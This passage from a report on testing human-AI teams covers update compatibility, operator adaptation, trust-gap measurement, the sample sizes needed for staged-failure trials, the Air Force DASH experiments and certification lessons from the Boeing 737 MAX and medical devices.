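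The compatibility score counts every old success equally, including those that operators didn't trust. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish this global measure from local compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular user trusted the system. A tester can estimate local compatibility from records of when the user relied on the system. Suppose an analyst accepted 60 of the old version's 80 correct outputs. If all eight new errors are among those 60, local compatibility is 52 ÷ 60, or 0.87. If none are, it is 1, and the analyst can safely rely on the new version in the same cases as before.

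The researchers also measured compatibility for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They trained one version of each model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second version always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At worst, the second version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the first had got right. Most updates involve a smaller change than this, so these scores may be unusually low.

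Developers can improve compatibility by changing what they penalise in training:

Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user. That could reduce disruption, but it would complicate testing because two operators who received the same update could face different errors.

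### How much of a gain comes from people?

People can also get more out of a better system by adapting to it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated this effect from the improvement in the system itself. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2, and others used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Each person made at least ten attempts, and software scored how closely each image matched the target.

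DALL-E 3 users got closer matches than DALL-E 2 users, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts mattered, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model alone improved the match by 0.0084, about half the total. The other half came from how DALL-E 3 users wrote their prompts.

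The division of the gain between people and the model depends on the order of the calculation. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through DALL-E 2, the match improved by only 0.0020, which could easily be due to chance. Starting from that comparison, people contributed 12% of the gain and the model 88%. Both splits are valid, because the longer prompts helped only when the model could use them. Testers should report the results for all four combinations of prompts and models instead of a single percentage for the human contribution.

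The experiment compared different people on different models, all in one session in December 2023, so it can't show how long people take to change their habits when a system they already know is updated.

Replaying old inputs works well for prompts, because people write them before they see the output, but it can't show which outputs an analyst would have accepted from a different model. Testers can still run archived images through both versions to fill in the compatibility table, if they keep the old version working. They should run both versions at the same time, as Jahani and colleagues did, in case the supplier has changed a model since the original trial.

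### A joint record of operator and system

To separate changes in people from changes in the system, testers need to record both for the same case. This is an invented entry for one image:

| Field | What testers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, its settings and the display | Model 3.2, default settings |
| Conditions | Features of the case, workload and procedures | Camera angle 15 degrees, 40 images an hour |
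| System correctness | Whether an independent check finds the output right | Wrong: missed a lorry |
| Operator prediction | Whether the operator expected a right output | Expected right, 80% sure |
| Reliance | Whether the operator accepted, checked or rejected it | Accepted without checking |
| Outcome | The team's result and its cost | Lorry missed |
| Exposure | Practice in total and with this version | 2,400 images, 60 with this version |

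The two exposure figures matter because an operator can be experienced at the task but new to the current version. If this analyst had made the same mistake after 2,000 images with model 3.2, outdated knowledge would be a less likely explanation.

Testers can ask operators for predictions on only a random sample of cases, to avoid slowing the work. They also need independent checks on a random sample of all outputs, because checking only the outputs that operators reject would miss the errors they accept.

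After an update, testers can group these entries by the four cells of the compatibility table. Operators who accept newly wrong outputs seem to be relying on what they knew about the old version, while those who reject newly right outputs seem to be avoiding failures that the developers have fixed. If both kinds of mistake become less common over the following weeks, operators are learning the new version. Testers can't see this in the total score, which also depends on the 72 images that both versions get right.

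Usage records without this detail are open to several explanations. In its February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of the agent's stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in length in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or taken on harder projects, and the product itself was improving. Anthropic says it can't measure these changes separately.

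The smooth curve is also weak evidence of how much the models contributed, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Testers can therefore mistake a change in who uses a system for a change in how people use it, unless they follow the same people across a release.

### Separating practice from the update

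With a record like this, testers can use a simple regression to estimate how much of a change comes from practice and how much from the update:

Score = a + b × practice + c × new version + d × practice since the update + e × difficulty

Practice is the number of images an operator has completed, in hundreds. "New version" is 1 after the update and 0 before it. The coefficient b is the gain from each hundred images of practice, c is the immediate effect of the update, and d is the extra gain per hundred images as the operator adapts. Each operator should have their own starting level, a, because some start out better than others.

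Suppose a is 70, b is 2, c is −6 and d is 3 (invented figures), and all the images are of average difficulty, which counts as zero. An analyst who has completed 500 images scores 70 + 10 = 80. The update immediately lowers the score to 74. After another 300 images, the score is 70 + 16 − 6 + 9 = 89. Without the update, practice would have raised it to 86.

Simply comparing 80 with 89 would attribute all nine points to the update, when six came from practice. Testing on the day of the update would make it look harmful. By this calculation, the analyst breaks even after 200 images, and whether that delay is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are in the meantime.

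These straight lines can fit the data only for a while, because learning slows with practice. The regression also estimates the update's effect on the whole team, which combines the effects of a better model and of operators' outdated knowledge. To track the operators themselves, testers can run the same regression on their prediction accuracy or on the share of wrong outputs they accept.

The formula can't make up for a poor test design. If everyone receives the update on the same day that the unit changes its procedures, no calculation can separate the effects of the two changes. Testers can prevent this in several ways.

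Testers can keep a randomly chosen group of operators on the old version and give both groups similar cases under the same procedures. If the updated group's score rises from 80 to 89 and the other group's from 80 to 86, the update added about three points. Withholding an update that fixes a dangerous fault would be hard to justify in live work, but the comparison group can use the old version in a simulator or on archived images. Both groups should then be tested under those conditions, since people may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

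Testers can stagger the rollout so that every unit gets the update, but at different, randomly chosen times. Suppose three units switch in weeks 4, 8 and 12, and each one's score drops just after its own switch. A change in the weather or in procedures across all units would not easily explain that pattern. Testers should compare each newly updated unit with units still waiting for the update, rather than with others that switched recently and may still be adapting. They should also ask whether operators have warned colleagues in other units about the new failures.

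**Testers can repeat a fixed set of cases.** If operators see the same images in January and July, easier images can't explain a higher score. But operators may remember the answers, so testers need several sets of equal difficulty and should mix the repeated cases with new ones. Testers also have to keep these images out of the model's training data. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation of lessons from its own testing, advises programmes to save data for future use, because the first division between training and test data is almost certain to be wrong.

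The fixed set is more useful with a frozen version of the system. If an analyst works through comparable images with model 3.1 in January and July, a change in the model can't explain a change in the score. But the analyst may have spent the months in between learning model 3.2 and be out of practice with model 3.1's failures, so a lower score wouldn't prove that the analyst had become worse at supervising AI in general. Testing the analyst on both versions in July would help show whether the decline is limited to model 3.1.

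### Tracking trust and trustworthiness together

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a testbed that tries to track both sides during a task. It is a chatbot with software that estimates, at every step, how much the user trusts it and how much trust it deserves. Both estimates run from 0 to 1, and the software subtracts one from the other:

Trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

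The chatbot displays a message if the gap in either direction exceeds a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task. Users who seem to trust it too much see a reminder to verify its output, and those who seem to trust it too little see a message that it generally performs well. Fifteen people used the testbed for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 logged steps.

The human estimate is based on a questionnaire. After each chatbot answer, participants reported whether they accepted or rejected it and gave four ratings, including how reliable and predictable it seemed. The reported decision has a weight of 0.845 in the new estimate, and the ratings 0.155. This estimate depends entirely on what participants report, unlike the trust-updating models that count a system's successes and failures.

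The machine estimate started from the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. A hidden observer then controlled how the estimate changed. Before a prompt went to the model, the observer could add instructions that made the answer worse or better, and recorded how serious the change was. The software combined these judgements using Dempster-Shafer theory, which weighs conflicting evidence and allows some belief to remain undecided.

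In one session, a participant without legal training had a trust estimate of 0.876 when the observer introduced a flaw that lowered the machine estimate to 0.492. The gap of 0.384 counts as too much trust. One step later, the participant's estimate fell to 0.650 and the gap narrowed to 0.158. The delay was built in, because the observer recorded the flaw before the participant had seen the answer. A tester who looked only at the first step would blame the participant for not reacting to something they hadn't seen yet.

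In 16 of 25 such degradations, the human estimate did not change at all, even one step later. Participants may have missed the flaws or thought them unimportant, but the estimate also stayed the same on 66 of the 93 steps (71%) where the observer did not try to correct or explain an answer. Unchanged estimates were normal in this testbed, as unchanged ratings were in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, so they aren't good evidence that people overlooked a particular flaw.

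The testbed's scoring method also created apparent trust problems. Every session began with a machine estimate of 0.925, taken from the MMLU score, while participants' starting estimates ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. All 15 participants therefore counted as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it. The researchers set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, where they considered mistakes most serious, but legal tasks exceeded their threshold least often (64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks) because the gaps between the two estimates were smaller.

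Corrections narrowed the gap between human trust and the machine estimate on all six occasions when participants seemed to trust the chatbot too much, even though the participant's trust rose in three of them. Each correction automatically raised the machine estimate, which narrows such a gap unless human trust rises just as far. An operator who trusted a faulty system would therefore seem better calibrated because someone had repaired it, even if the operator had learned nothing.

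Ding and colleagues conclude that a single gap can't show which side caused it, and that the next version should keep the evidence behind each estimate. They also want to replace the observer with automatic monitoring, because the researchers' own judgements currently determine how trustworthy the machine appears. The study had 15 participants, used artificial tasks and kept trust scores visible on the screen throughout, so its results are better evidence about the testbed than about its users. To test operators, the software would need to record whether each output was right and what the operator did with it.

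### Monitoring after the system enters service

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing advises test planners to consider evaluating both the system and its users once the system is in service, partly because military users often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over their tasks. The guidebook also recommends adapting training when the AI's behaviour changes, monitoring performance in the field and testing a model again after retraining. Programmes should identify deviations from expected behaviour and have a process for deciding when to intervene.

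A system's performance can change without a software update. The guidebook mentions a dirty camera lens and a new lightweight hardware component as changes that could make an AI less effective. If analysts reject more outputs while the lens is dirty, they may be responding correctly to worse images. The joint record would then show lower system correctness with the same software version.

Methods for monitoring people alongside the system are still immature. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They treat human factors as one of six kinds of monitoring, and list capturing feedback loops between people and AI as one of its challenges. It is still unclear how often to monitor.

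Since nobody has established the right interval, it makes sense to retest operators when something happens that could make their knowledge, reliance or skill out of date. These events would be reasonable triggers:

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| An update introduces errors where operators relied on the old version | Predictions of success and failure on the changed cases |
| The system gets worse in some condition without an update | Whether operators know the new limit and act on it |
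| The system moves to a new task, place or sensor | Boundary awareness in the new conditions |
| The display, procedures, default settings or workload change | Reliance on right and wrong outputs |
| Operators accept more wrong outputs although the system is unchanged | Takeover skill, with staged failures |
| An operator returns from a long absence | Unaided and takeover skill |
| An accident or near miss occurs | The failure mode involved, including with other operators |
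| None of these happens for six months | A short sample of all the measures |

The six-month limit is a starting point and is not based on research. An organisation could shorten it if routine retests keep finding problems or if a rare failure could kill someone.

Whether an update triggers retesting should depend on how much harm its new errors could do as well as how many there are. A Patriot update might preserve 999 of every 1,000 correct classifications and still start to label one type of friendly aircraft as a missile. That change alone should trigger retesting of the crews, whatever the compatibility score. Dozens of new errors in a model that sorts archive photographs might need only a note to its users. The authority that approved the earlier version should decide separately whether the update voids that approval.

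Most retests can be short. After a minor update, an analyst could predict whether the model will be right on each of 20 images, half of them from cases where its performance changed. If the analyst's predictions still fit the old version, the unit can explain what changed, provide practice and test again with different images. A full trial is necessary only when the short test reveals a serious problem or the update changes the operator's job.

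Employers may not know that a system has been updated, particularly if another company hosts the model. To detect changes, they can run the same set of cases through the system every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. Many AI systems give different answers to the same question even without an update, so testers should first run each case several times to learn how much variation is normal. A larger change is a reason to recheck the system's accuracy and then find out whether the operators have noticed.

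## How many operators, trials and staged failures does a sound test need?

The numbers needed depend on what testers want to claim. To claim with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than about 1% of a system's failures, testers need roughly 300 independent staged failures with no misses. If 20 operators share those 300 failures, the same result may only support a claim that they miss fewer than about 4%, because responses from the same operator can be correlated. Operators who each face 15 staged failures may also start watching for them more than they would in ordinary service.

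### A plan for one aid

The aid, the plan and its numbers are invented. For each unidentified radar track, the aid recommends that air-defence operators ignore it, send another identification query or engage. The failure that matters most is a recommendation to engage a friendly aircraft. An operator who accepts that recommendation has missed the failure.

Before recruiting anyone, the testers write down two claims that the test should support or refute: operators make more correct decisions with the aid than without it, and they accept fewer than 4% of wrong recommendations to engage. The testers set the threshold in advance because, once they have seen the results, they can always choose one that the team passes.

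To test the first claim, testers need a human-only condition, in which operators use their existing tools with the aid switched off, and a team condition, with the aid on. They add an AI-only condition, in which simulation software carries out all the aid's recommendations, to find out whether the operators improve on the aid. This condition needs no operators, so testers can run thousands of tracks through it. The human-only condition is worth including because, as the National Academies point out, a team can do worse than its people would do without AI.

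SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from a European aviation project, advises testers to compare conditions that differ only in the variable under study. Testers also need enough repetitions and must balance the order of conditions, because people learn and tire. In this plan, each operator therefore works both with and without the aid, on different sets of tracks of similar difficulty. Half start with the aid and half without it.

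A rough formula gives the number of operators for this comparison:

Operators needed ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of individual gains ÷ smallest gain worth detecting)²

If operators' gains from the aid have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the smallest average gain worth having is five points, testers need 8 × (10/5)² = 32 operators. The factor of 8 gives an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. If a unit can spare only 20 operators, the test can reliably detect only an average gain of about six points or more.

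The testers draw the 20 operators at random from the unit's roster, with newer and experienced operators in their real proportions. Suppose 40% of the unit is experienced and misses 1% of failures, while the other 60% misses 6%. The whole unit then misses 4%, but a hand-picked crew of experienced operators would miss 1%, and more trials with that crew would only make the wrong figure look more precise. All 20 must first reach the required training standard, which the Army's crews had not done before their test of the improved Patriot.

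The setting has to be representative too. The National Academies describe a system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. For the air-defence aid, testers should use the unit's real consoles, communications and shift lengths, and include the other jobs operators do while they watch the screen.

Each operator attends five sessions over six months and uses the aid in routine training between them. Every session includes normal and high workload, in random order:

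| Workload | Tracks with the aid on | Tracks with the aid off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (30 tracks an hour) | 60 | 30 |
| High (90 tracks an hour) | 60 | 30 |

In each four-hour session, the testers stage three failures among the 120 tracks with the aid on. Two come from the list of known failure modes that training covers. The third is unfamiliar, such as a clock fault that makes a slow aircraft look fast. A failure is unfamiliar to an operator only the first time, so the testers need five different ones. They vary the order between operators and ask them not to discuss what they saw. They also include surprising recommendations that are correct.

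Over the five sessions, each operator handles 600 tracks with the aid and meets 15 staged failures. The whole trial has 300 staged failures and takes 400 hours of operators' time. The developers must leave the aid unchanged throughout.

### What 300 staged failures can prove

Suppose the operators catch all 300. Their true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n failures without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

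Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of a miss, the testers fixed the number of trials in advance, and they recorded every miss. The result applies to actual service only if the staged failures resemble real ones.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because an operator who misses one failure is more likely than others to miss the next. The within-person correlation measures this tendency. At 0, one operator's results are no more alike than those of different operators. At 1, each operator either catches everything or misses everything. A standard correction reduces the number of trials accordingly:

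Effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation]

With 15 trials per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 300 trials count as about 79 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3 ÷ 79, or 3.8% (3.7% with the exact version of the first formula). This narrowly supports the claim of fewer than 4%.

A simple case shows why extra trials with the same people add so little. Suppose one operator in seven misses 23% of failures and the rest miss none, which gives a correlation of about 0.2 and an average miss rate of just over 3%. A random group of 20 has about a 5% chance of including no weak operators. Such a group will catch every failure, however many the testers stage, so only adding operators can reduce this risk.

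The correction assumes that operators are a random sample of the people who will use the system and that each has the same number of trials. It is also approximate, because statisticians designed it for averages, not for results with no misses. In the example with the weak operators, it errs slightly on the cautious side.

Testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests, because a trial without misses shows no differences between operators. Those without earlier data should report the bound for several possible correlations. In this plan, the bound would be 2.4% at a correlation of 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.4.

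To bring the bound down to 1% at a correlation of 0.2, still with no misses, testers would need these numbers:

| Staged failures per operator | Operators | Staged failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 108 | 540 |
| 15 | 76 | 1,140 |
| 30 | 68 | 2,040 |

With only 20 operators, the effective number can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, so the bound can't fall below about 3%.

Dividing the results into groups weakens them further. The plan includes 100 unfamiliar failures, five for each operator. If operators catch them all, the effective number is 56 and the bound is 5.4%. This bound applies only to the five unfamiliar failure modes in the test. To generalise to a sixth, testers need to stage more kinds of failure, because they would learn little about it from repeating the same five.

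A rule that allows no misses will also reject many good teams. A team with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a miss. A rule that allows one miss would reject fewer good teams, but it needs about 475 trials to support the same 1% claim.

### When real failures are rare

Suppose the aid gives a wrong recommendation once in 1,000 tracks. Twenty operators working at the normal pace would need 500 hours each to encounter a combined 300 natural failures. The plan therefore stages one failure in every 40 tracks, 25 times the natural rate, but this may make operators more watchful.

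Testers can look for this effect by separating each operator's first staged failure from the rest. Suppose operators miss six of the 20 first failures and 14 of the 280 later ones. The overall miss rate is 6.7%, but it is 30% for the first failures, which came as a surprise, and 5% for the later ones. The 30% rate is probably the better guide to how operators will perform in service, where they may go months without seeing a failure, but it is much less precise because it is based on only 20 failures. Even if operators caught all 20, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 14%.

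One remedy is to give each person a single surprise. Anthropic did this in its dangerous-command experiment, where 1,053 testers were enough to estimate the catch rate to within about two percentage points. Few military units have hundreds of operators to spare, and each operator can be surprised this way only once. Casner and colleagues compromised by giving each of 16 airline pilots three hidden faults. Even a single failure isn't a complete surprise to someone who knows they are in a test.

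Operators are less likely to expect a failure after a long period without one. Testers could hide one staged failure a month among the thousands of correct recommendations in each operator's routine simulator training. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. At that rate, 20 operators of the air-defence aid would take 15 months to encounter 300 failures between them, and by then the developers would probably have replaced the version under test. Testers must also keep staged failures away from live weapons.

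In a flight simulator or a simulated air battle, real people respond to an artificial situation, so testers can stage failures that would be too dangerous elsewhere. Simulations like Singh and Szajnfarber's also simulate the people. Such software can generate a million failures overnight, but testers can't use it to measure how often real operators would miss them.

Fully automated simulation is more useful for finding out how often the aid fails and in what conditions. Testers can then combine this with the miss rate from real operators:

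Uncaught failures per recommendation = aid's failure rate × operators' miss rate

If the aid fails once in 1,000 recommendations and operators miss 3.8% of failures, about four recommendations in 100,000 will be wrong and go unnoticed. This calculation assumes that staged failures are as hard to notice as real ones and that operators are as alert when the aid fails once in 1,000 recommendations as when it fails once in 40. The second assumption is doubtful, so a cautious tester could instead use the 14% bound from the first failures, which gives 14 in 100,000.

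Simulated tracks may also be cleaner than real ones. The National Academies argue that testbeds without real-world uncertainty leave out a critical element of research on human-AI teams. A few days in the field, with real radar returns and friendly aircraft whose transponders are off, would show whether the simulator made the operators' job too easy, but wouldn't produce enough failures to estimate a miss rate.

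For this unit, the best compromise is to run the plan as written, report the first failures separately, and hide one more in routine training a few months after the last session. If operators miss far more of these late failures, the 3.8% bound doesn't apply to ordinary service.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run several experiments with AI aids that recommend actions, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH 3, in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and a military software team built tools to propose courses of action, which are plans for problems such as an air strike or the relocation of aircraft from a damaged base. Operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

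According to DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. DVIDS quotes the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying the machines were up to 90% faster. That figure doesn't quite match the reported times, since cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave nearly two minutes.

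These results compare people with the best of several machines, which favours the machines. As an invented example, suppose seven tools are equally good, with 85% of their plans viable in the long run, and each produces 20 plans. The top scorer would average about 95% through luck alone. DVIDS doesn't give the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so readers can't tell how much of the 97% was luck. The Air Force could check by running the winning tool again on new problems.

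The human score is also a poor baseline. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund says the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. The organisers also replaced the operators' usual classified networks and data with unclassified approximations. The tools were also given unfamiliar material, but the developers of the one that scored 97% had reformatted all the briefing data for it. Ohlund says none of the tools was ready for operational use.

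The main omission for a tester of human-machine teams is that the published figures cover people's plans and machines' plans, but not the plans that people produced with a machine's help. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said that they increased her trust in it. Whether that trust was well calibrated depends on whether operators noticed what was wrong with the other 20%. The public accounts don't include how many flawed plans operators accepted, or whether operators could predict when a tool would fail.

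Even with complete records, a short experiment with such a good tool would show little about the errors operators miss. If only 3% of its plans are flawed, operators would have to review about 10,000 plans to see 300 flawed ones, so the organisers would need to plant flawed plans among the good ones.

DASH 2, in July 2025, came closer to a team test. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, and that researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. But most of the published numbers describe the software's output. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force said a change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share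 of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90%. If 70% were valid, an operator would have to avoid about 90 invalid solutions for each problem.

Those errors may be hard to see. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that developers often sat beside the operators and changed their software in response to what they heard. Some ran through the simulation themselves while airmen instructed them. This is a good way to improve a tool quickly, but it makes the event a developmental test. An operational test would need a finished tool and operators who had not helped to build it.

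The order of the runs can also exaggerate a gain. In the first DASH experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers completed a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new tools. They may have done better the second time partly because they had practised.

Published accounts of later experiments have not filled these gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for three kinds of decision in an experiment called MASH. One captain said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now complete five or six tasks with the tool's help. But the team had also had a week of practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. The tools were changing too. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission dominance* that the number and quality of submitted plans rose sharply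 in the second week, after developers had acted on operators' feedback. Ohlund described faster decisions as an initial trend and said that data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026).

Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, which is the right comparison. Software showed operators and developers the measurements from each run straight away, but the article gives no planning times, viability rates or counts of missed errors.

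### The Pentagon's call for a standard test system

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, issued a call named MYSTIC DEPOT with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They asked companies for a standard way to test AI systems, including the teams they form with people. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026), the government wants test tasks suited to its own work and an "evaluation harness", which is software that can connect to any supplier's AI, run it through those tasks and score the results.

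Specialists would use the evaluation harness to assess workload, usability and mission performance with humans alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the announcement, quoted by Peck in Military Times, evaluation must show whether human-AI teams achieve better results than humans or AI alone. The harness should also simulate failing networks and hostile attempts to manipulate the AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) adds that the test tasks must resist gaming and have clear scoring rules and fair baselines.

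Requiring all three conditions would correct the main weakness in the published DASH 3 results. But software can fully automate only the AI-only condition. A harness can present scenarios and record decisions in the other two, but each new trial still needs operators. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, a six-month trial like the one for the air-defence aid will always end after the version it tested has been replaced. An agency could run the AI-only tests on every release and call in operators only when the model's failures change enough to affect the operators' work.

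The published descriptions of the call also don't mention how often operators accept wrong outputs. The agencies could measure this with the same harness if suppliers designed it to insert failures and record each operator's response. Companies had until 24 March 2026 to reply. There appears to be no public report of a contract, so it is unclear whether anyone is building the system.

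## Can human interaction with an AI system be certified?

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system, person or procedure meets stated requirements for a stated use. Authorities already certify aircraft, pilots and training courses. They could also certify that operators with particular training work safely enough with one version of an AI system in one job. But there is no agreed standard for this, because current rules require operators to understand an AI system without specifying how well.

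### What an authority could certify

For the invented air-defence aid, which recommends whether to ignore, query or engage a radar track, an authority could certify any of these:

| What the authority certifies | What the finding means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The aid and its display | The aid is accurate enough, and a trained operator can read its recommendations and overrule them in time | Whether a given unit's operators have that training |
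| The operator | This person has shown the required knowledge and skill | Whether the person will keep that skill, or can apply it to a new version |
| The training and procedures | The course covers the known failure modes and what to do about each | Whether the people who took the course learned it |
| The combination, for a stated use | Operators with this training, using this version at this workload, accept no more than a stated share of wrong recommendations | What happens in any other use |

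A human-machine team can fail even if each part passes its own tests. When the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the crew had followed their rules and the computer had run as programmed. A certifying authority would have had to examine the crew, the computer and the returning aircraft together to find the weakness.

### How aviation divides the work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies large aircraft partly under rule 25.1302, which covers flight-deck equipment. A manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained to use the equipment can safely perform all the tasks it is meant for. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help them manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The FAA accepts several kinds of evidence, from design descriptions to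 trials in a simulator or in flight, but the rule sets no maximum number of errors. Europe has an equivalent rule.

The rule assumes that pilots are trained, so other approvals have to ensure that they are. To fly a large airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft. An FAA panel, the Flight Standardization Board, examines each new type and recommends what training its pilots need. US airline captains must then pass a proficiency check every 12 months and complete either a check or approved simulator training every six months.

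The pilot checks do have pass marks. In a steep turn, for example, a candidate for an airline transport licence must stay within 100 feet of the assigned altitude and 10 knots of the assigned airspeed. An examiner can measure both deviations within minutes. The qualification to fly passengers lapses if the pilot doesn't return for the next check.

A pass mark is evidence only of the skills that the check covers. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots, who had presumably passed their recent checks. When the researchers introduced an unfamiliar airspeed fault, 15 of the pilots set off the stall warning. An authority that used this system for AI operators would have to include unfamiliar failures in the checks and change those failures regularly.

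### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

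Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop such a malfunction. It assumed they would notice the stabiliser moving on its own and follow an existing procedure, which included cutting power to its motor. Aviation authorities had long allowed this kind of assumption. European guidance on safety assessments lets a manufacturer treat the crew's corrective action as certain if the failure is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them. It also states that putting a number on crew error isn't feasible.

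Treating crews' recovery from a fault as "certain" can greatly understate the risk of an accident. Suppose a dangerous sensor fault occurs once in a million flights and 40% of crews fail to recover from it (invented figures). An assessment that assumes every crew recovers predicts no accidents from this fault, while one that uses the measured rate predicts one every 2.5 million flights.

Boeing tested its assumption in conditions that were too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that the company's test pilots had faced uncommanded stabiliser movements in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that would cause them. In the accidents, that failure also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds,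 but one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee.

Crews also varied in how they handled the malfunction. The day before the Indonesian crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they eventually cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the malfunction. They knew the remedy and cut the power too, but couldn't complete it because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

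Dividing the approvals made the problem harder to see. The safety assessment depended on how pilots would respond, but the FAA group that set the training requirements lacked the facts it needed to prepare pilots. Those already qualified on the previous 737 needed only a short computer-based course for the MAX, and the manuals did not explain MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group about how MCAS worked. A jury acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.

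A sounder test would have reproduced the sensor failure, with all its alerts, in a simulator flown by ordinary airline pilots who didn't know what was coming. The Safety Board recommended that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about pilots' responses. Before the MAX could return to service in the United States, the FAA required new software that compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act. It also required simulator training for pilots.

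### Medical devices and representative users

US medical-device rules require manufacturers to validate that a device meets its users' needs in its intended use. Since February 2026 the rules have done this by incorporating ISO 13485, an international quality standard. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to test people's use of a device in its non-binding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016).

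The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those where a mistake could seriously harm someone. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients, then receive the training that real users would get. After a delay in which they may forget some of it, they perform the critical tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. Testers watch for errors and near misses, then ask participants what caused them.

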